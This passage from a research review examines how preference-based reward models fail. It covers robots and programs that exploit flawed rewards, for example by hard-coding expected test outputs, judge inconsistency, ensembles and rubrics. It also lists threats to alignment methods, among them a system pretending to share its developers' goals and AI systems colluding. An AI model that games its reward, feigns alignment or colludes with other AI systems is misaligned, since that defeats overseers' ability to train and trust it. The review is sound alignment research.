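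Robot tasks provide an even clearer example because researchers can measure success directly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks on over 52,000 comparisons each. The reward models predicted labels well on comparisons held out from training, but policies trained with these models often failed. Rater bias could not have caused the failures, because the labels came from the true reward.

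| Task | Accuracy on held-back labels | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot illustrates causal confusion, in which a reward model relies on something that merely accompanies success. Nearly all the example movements approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

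The optimisation itself worked as intended, since the reward model gave this policy an average score of 277, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person reliably. For the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs, such as the robot's joint angles, greatly improved the results. This is harder with text, because nobody can list in advance which features of an answer are irrelevant.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

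Developers often choose between reward models by how accurately they predict preferences. This can identify models that are clearly too weak. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out labels were equally robust to optimisation, whether that error came from using a larger model or more data.

But accuracy is a poor guide when reward models are similar. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, varying only the random starting points. On the summaries and the chatbot answers, accuracy within each group had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs usually disagreed about which of 16 answers was best. Training a policy on one model widened these disagreements.

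Rafailov and colleagues found little or no link between how accurately a DPO model classified preferences and how good its summaries were. An apparent link in one related method arose only because larger models did better on both measures. Tien and colleagues found cases where a more accurate reward model led to a worse policy.

A benchmark that pools answers to different prompts can also overstate how well a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt. Suppose 80% of the variation in quality comes from the prompts, because some questions are easier to answer well than others. If a reward model's scores reflected only the difficulty of each question, they would have a correlation of 0.89 with quality but would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes a recent audit by Landesberg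 that found this effect in practice. Across 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, an AI judge was much less helpful for picking the best of four answers than its overall correlation with the labels suggested.

RewardBench 2, which also tests whether reward models can pick the best of four answers, avoids that problem. But its answers don't come from the policy the developer is about to train. A more relevant test would take several answers to the same prompt from a partly trained policy, have people compare them, and check whether the reward model still ranks them as people do.

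### How far can a developer push?

The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies with the same KL divergence had about the same gold score whether or not they were trained with the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

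Both methods require the developer to know where the peak is. With real users there is no gold score, so the developer needs another way to judge the outputs, and that judge can make the same errors as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same human labels, and also with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels. They found more overoptimisation when they used PaLM 2. A developer who relies on an evaluator trained on the same preferences may therefore stop too late.

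Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M),

where K is the KL limit and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, there isn't enough information in the labels to support further gains. Doubling the labels adds only log 2, or about 0.7, to the useful KL limit. For best-of-n sampling, this means roughly twice as many labels justify drawing twice as many answers.

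They tested the theory with labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula predicts that this 500-fold increase in labels raises the maximum gain by only about 40%, and the highest gold score grew about that slowly. With the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted as well as one based on the square root of log M, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The formula also leaves out constants that vary by task, so a developer could use it to adjust a KL limit that already works, but not to choose the first one.

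Another approach is to combine several reward models, so that a policy can't succeed by exploiting the errors of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on labels from a gold model, after reversing a quarter of the labels. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Either method eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty, equivalent to η = 100. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final score.

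Eisenstein and colleagues had less success with human labels. On the summarisation task, best-of-n outputs chosen by ensembles of five large reward models from separate pretraining runs won 90% of comparisons with the base policy. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose models shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. But the rise in lists and the doubling of length also happened with ensembles, because all five models made the same mistake.

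Afrin and Shihab explain why adding more models doesn't solve this. If J reward models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = variance of one model's error × [1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of its original value, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share. Detecting that error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or a test of whether the answer is correct, as does detecting biases that raters share.

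New labels can supply some of that evidence. The developer trains for a while, asks raters to compare the policy's latest answers, updates the reward model and continues training. Lists would then be common in the new comparisons, and raters could show whether they want so many. Gao and colleagues extend their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, one long round would gain at most 1.8 points, while four rounds covering the same distance would gain 4.3.

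This estimate is probably optimistic because it relies on each round repeating the steep early part of the curve, and a policy that has already improved should have less left to gain. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short, and they didn't test it. Fresh labels also cost money every round, whereas a KL penalty adds almost no expense.

New comparisons correct the reward model only where raters judge soundly. If raters like flattery or can't see that a program is faulty, they will favour the same behaviour in every round, and the updated reward model will predict these choices more accurately.

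## Can other training signals avoid these assumptions?

If raters make the same mistakes in every round of comparisons, a developer can look for a training signal that doesn't come from them. The main candidates are AI judges that follow written principles, automatic checks, rubrics and written critiques, and systems that ask about their goals as they work. The table shows how each affects the five premises and what it assumes in their place.

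| | AI judge | Automatic check | Rubric or critique | System that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters hold a preference | Dropped: the judge applies a rule | Dropped | Partly kept: people judge one quality at a time | Kept |
| Choices follow the size of the gap | Kept, for the judge | Dropped | Kept, for whoever does the scoring | Kept |
| One score represents everyone | Kept | Kept, in the choice of check | Kept, in the weights | Kept if it serves several people |
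| Preferences stay put | Partly dropped: users can't sway the judge, but principles can go out of date | Mostly dropped: a valid proof stays valid | Partly dropped: criteria can go out of date | Kept |
| A higher score means a better result | Kept | Kept | Kept | Weakened: the system treats its score as a guess |
| New assumption | The judge applies the principles as their authors meant them | The check captures the goal | The list of criteria is complete | The real goal is among those the system considers |

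### AI judges and written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model takes the rater's place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain that people usually write a constitution, a set of rules for how the system should behave, and an evaluator model judges the outputs of the model in training by those rules. For example, the evaluator might see two answers and an instruction to pick the one less likely to help someone commit a crime. The developer records its choice as a preference label, and the rest of the procedure can be the same as in RLHF, including the Bradley–Terry formula.

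Labels cost less when a model judges answers by written rules, and the model doesn't get tired or bored. But people still write the rules, and the model has usually been trained on human feedback already, so it may favor long or agreeable answers as human raters do.

An evaluator can also be consistent without being right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two old models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters each scored 300 answers three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with each other. Repeating a question is therefore a poor test of an AI judge, although larger models may do much better than these two.

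In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), models judged much less consistently when their instructions were reworded. The study gave five models an original set of judging instructions and four paraphrases, and measured agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the wording stayed the same and the models ran with almost no randomness, κ was 0.89. Across different wordings it averaged 0.40 in the detailed results, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten people who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

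Agreement across wordings was higher when models judged whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69) than when they rated open-ended answers (0.28). The paraphrases may not have been perfectly equivalent, since people scored them 76 out of 100 for describing the same task. Even so, people's judgments varied much less across the wordings than the models' did.

When the wording stayed fixed but the models ran with a normal amount of randomness, κ fell to 0.39, so rewording changed the verdicts about as much as ordinary random variation did. Combining the verdicts from several wordings averaged out some of this variation and made the results much more stable. Combining wordings selectively achieved 86% of the full benefit with about twice the computation of a single wording, instead of five times. A bias shared across wordings would remain, because every wording goes to the same model.

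### Do AI judges' choices form cycles?

Researchers can test AI judges for circular preferences far more easily than they can test people, because a model can compare every pair in a set. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, but a low cycle rate can still affect many documents. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a 1% rate would produce a cycle in about 43% of documents if triples were independent.

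Longer answers seem to cause more preference cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, but it leaves out some triples that can't form a cycle, which raises these rates.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random errors around a single ranking could explain cycles in the preferences of seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They violated the strong version of transitivity more often than any single ranking with independent noise would predict, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed. In one case, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to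 sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb conflicting values from the many people whose writing and feedback they learn from. That may be part of the explanation, but fitting one model's choices about half-lives took the equivalent of more than four rankings, even though half-lives have only one correct order. Several rankings can reflect factual confusion as well as conflicting values. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't guarantee that one score can represent the choices.

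*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that such inconsistencies matter less than they seem to, because most of them occur between options of nearly equal quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two scores, so reversing a near-tie barely changes it. In the paper's experiments, six models compared school texts and student essays that people had already rated. One small model made the same choice only 22% of the time when the order of two texts was swapped, while another did so 78% of the time. Yet the two models' rankings of the school texts matched the teachers' ranking almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

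This is reassuring for ranking a fixed set of texts, but training can amplify the way a judge breaks ties. Suppose a judge slightly favours the longer of two equally good answers, and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher. If the base policy gives the long and short versions equally often, training at η = 5 makes it give the long one 73% of the time. Near-ties also become more common as a policy improves and its answers become more alike.

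### Automatic checks

Some tasks can be scored without a judge. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A proof checker verifies that each line of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from the lines before it. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, attention or mood.

A person still has to specify what counts as a pass, and the specification can miss the goal. For example, a program can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement means what they intended. If the statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof that is useless.

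A gap in the tests does more damage when the task is harder. Suppose 20% of the base policy's programs are correct and another 1% are faulty but pass the tests. The exact solution for the trained policy multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so under strong optimization pressure about 95% of the output is correct. If only 0.1% of the base policy's programs are correct and 1% are still faulty but pass, the same training makes about 91% of the output faulty. Adding tests therefore helps most where correct solutions are rare. The weak tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment left a gap of this kind.

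Many tasks have no such check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. It explains that automatic rules work for tasks such as mathematics and running code, while reward models that write out their reasoning can cover a much wider range, including role play and social skills. Developers can therefore use automatic checks where they exist and reward models elsewhere. Even within a coding task, tests can't show whether another programmer will find the program easy to understand.

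A "verifiable reward" can also depend on human preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard way to train these reasoning reward models is to have them write a critique and a verdict, then reward them when the verdict matches the recorded preference label. A computer can check the match, but the label is still a rater's choice, so the method keeps the assumptions that come with using such choices.

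### Rubrics and written critiques

Because a reward model has only two possible verdicts, it can often be right for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues tested how often models picked the answer that people preferred but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the one a person wrote, so some of these critiques may have identified real faults that the person missed.

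They then used the human critiques in training. A model earned nothing for a wrong verdict, 1 point for a right one, and a bonus if its main arguments also matched the human critique. Adding the bonus produced more accurate verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone. Because human critiques are expensive to collect, they trained another model to predict the bonus where none existed.

Unlike a bare label, a written critique shows what the rater noticed. If a rater writes that they preferred an answer because it was kinder, the reward model is less likely to learn that they like lists just because the answer contained one. But this relies on raters knowing and reporting their real reasons. Critiques also create a new target to exploit. Wang and colleagues avoided rewarding a model for the share of points in a rater's critique that it mentioned, because doing so tended to cause reward hacking.

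A rubric sets out the criteria in advance. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and one point for plain language. A doctor, the developer or another language model can write it, and a person or an AI judge can apply it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* similarly recommends dividing annotation into dimensions and deciding what the labels are for in each. A doctor could then judge whether medical advice is correct, while patients judge whether it is clear.

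Some criteria are much harder for AI judges to score than others. Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around an AI judge's score had to be to include the average human score at least 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the range covered about three values for relevance but nearly all five for fluency, partly because almost all the summaries were similarly fluent.

Rubrics still require an overall judgment. If one answer is more accurate and another is kinder, the points assigned to each quality determine which answer scores higher. Whoever sets those points makes explicit a trade-off that raters would otherwise make implicitly, so others can inspect and challenge it more easily. Training may sacrifice any quality the rubric leaves out, because that quality earns no points.

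### Systems that ask

In all these methods, the developer decides on a reward and the system then maximises it. In an assistance game, the system is instead meant to satisfy a person's goal without being told at the start what it is. It assigns probabilities to the possible goals, updates them when the person acts or answers a question, and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Asking a question is worthwhile when the answer could change what the system does.

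Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants A and a 40% chance that they want B. The right choice earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1 point, and asking the user first subtracts 0.1. Choosing A immediately has an expected value of 0.2. If the user gives the right answer 90% of the time, asking first raises this to 0.7. If the user is right only 60% of the time, asking lowers it to 0.1, because even an answer of "B" would only make the two options equally likely.

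The assistant therefore still needs a model of how people choose. If the user says "A" regardless of what they want, perhaps because A came first, the answer contains no information about their preference. But an assistant that assumes the user's answers are 90% accurate would become 93% sure of A. Uncertainty protects the assistant only against the kinds of error that its model allows for.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply a related idea to a robot arm. A person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying coffee, but may pay too little attention to some features, such as the distance from the cup to people nearby. The robot estimates which features the person taught poorly, asks for comparisons that focus on them, and tells the person what to look at. The formula is still Bradley–Terry, but with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

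P(person picks A over B) = σ(sum over features of βᵢ × wᵢ × difference in feature i),

where wᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i. A βᵢ of 0 means that they ignored the feature when choosing.

In simulations, the better-targeted questions improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, both the targeting and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned. The method assumes that people follow the explanation completely, so a user who still considers the cup's distance from a laptop when answering a question about people could mislead it. It also needs a list of candidate features and can't ask about anything not on the list.

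### Should preferences be the target at all?

A more basic objection is that even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would be the wrong thing to train on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences from the values and reasons behind them. A preference only ranks one option above another. Two people may prefer the same answer, one because it is honest and the other because it is brief, but they will disagree when honesty requires a longer answer. To predict what people would endorse in new situations, a system has to learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness as well as the choices people make based on them.

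People may also be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. You might prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly cheaper flight there, should make you prefer it, but if they are incomparable, it may not. The Bradley–Terry formula represents both cases as a gap of 0, so it can't distinguish them.

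They also argue that expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences deserve to be satisfied. People can want to harm others, or get used to oppressive conditions and stop wanting anything better. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. A developer who adds up these preferences learns how much users would enjoy the chatbot, but not whether it should reproduce the stories.

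Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would respect its user's values, help them think through hard choices without making those choices for them, and refuse to harm others. Such a norm could require the college admissions chatbot from the earlier example to tell students about grants they might need, even if most customers would rather not read about them.

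They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters who judge which answer follows instructions better are applying a standard, and usually aren't reporting what they would want as users. On this view, their labels are evidence about the standard. Much of RLHF practice could stay the same, but a developer would have a reason to overrule a majority of raters who applied the standard badly. Preferences are commonly confused with values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

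### Replies from the preference side

Defenders of preferences can answer that they mean what people would want if they were well informed and had thought it over, rather than whatever people happen to click on. This definition handles mistakes and ignorance, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution. But they object that some changes in values, such as those that follow a new way of life, don't make a person better informed, so more information can't settle which values count. Kanwal and Tran add that preferences exist at several levels, from momentary wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level has authority. Informed preferences are also harder to observe than ordinary ones, so a developer needs stronger assumptions to infer them.

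*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated preferences and calls for AI that is accurate rather than flattering. But it justifies this standard by appealing to the kind of AI people aspire to when they reflect, which is very close to an informed preference.

A second reply is that norms have to come from people too. People asked which rules an assistant should follow may never have thought about the question, and their answers can depend on wording or change over time. If groups disagree, someone also has to combine their views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on a limited set of norms to be easier than agreement on a ranking of every outcome, and they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to where they haven't reached agreement. But predicting what people would agree to requires assumptions about them much like those behind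 informed preferences.

Even so, a constitution contains far fewer judgments than a preference dataset, so people can spend longer on each one, give reasons and test different wordings. They can also see what they have agreed to, which is hard with a reward model. This makes some mistakes easier to find, though their conclusions can still be wrong.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) goes further and prefers axioms fixed in advance, such as transitivity, to the patterns in people's choices. To combine several people's rankings, it suggests keeping only what they all agree on. In the earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three answers A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A. All the raters put B above C but agree on nothing else, so this rule excludes C and leaves the choice between A and B open. The rule avoids imposing a disputed ranking, but a system that has to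 give one answer still needs another way to choose.

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends preference-based methods against the criticism that they have no fixed principles and depend on local comparisons and constant revision. Pattison considers these features strengths, because people can often recognise and reduce an obvious harm without agreeing on what an ideal system would do. This is a good defence where harms are visible. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o without first settling what perfect helpfulness means. The defence is weaker where raters like the harmful behaviour or can't see it, because their comparisons then give nobody a reason to revise anything.

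### Would the alternatives fail together?

Because every signal has weaknesses, developers may want to combine several. Dung and Mai explain that the benefit depends on whether the methods fail independently. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they always fail together. Even a small chance of shared failure limits the benefit. Suppose each method still fails 10% of the time overall, but there is a 1% chance of a condition that makes every method fail. If the methods otherwise fail independently, two methods would both fail about 1.8% of the time, and adding eight more would reduce the chance that all fail only to about 1%.

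Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system, share five of these conditions:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Later training on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in general.
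- Judging an output is not much easier than producing it.
- The system behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

The three differ only in that AI feedback and weak-to-strong training can also fail if AI systems collude with each other. Replacing human raters with an AI judge therefore adds a way to fail without removing any of the others on this list. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they record only whether each condition threatens a method, not how likely that condition is. An AI judge may still make some of the shared failures less likely, for instance by catching errors that people would miss.

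They think a better combination might be debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly. In their analysis, debate protects against early deception but not against collusion or the difficulty of judging some tasks. Representation engineering helps with those two problems but not with early deception. Both could still fail if the system behaves differently outside training, and nobody has shown that debate works for training a leading model.

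Agreement between an AI judge and a reward model, like agreement within an ensemble of reward models, is weak evidence if human feedback shaped both, because both may have learned the same rater errors, such as favoring a confident tone. A unit test can expose that error in code, since tone doesn't affect whether a program runs. No such test exists for a message to a grieving friend, so any further check still relies on someone's judgment.
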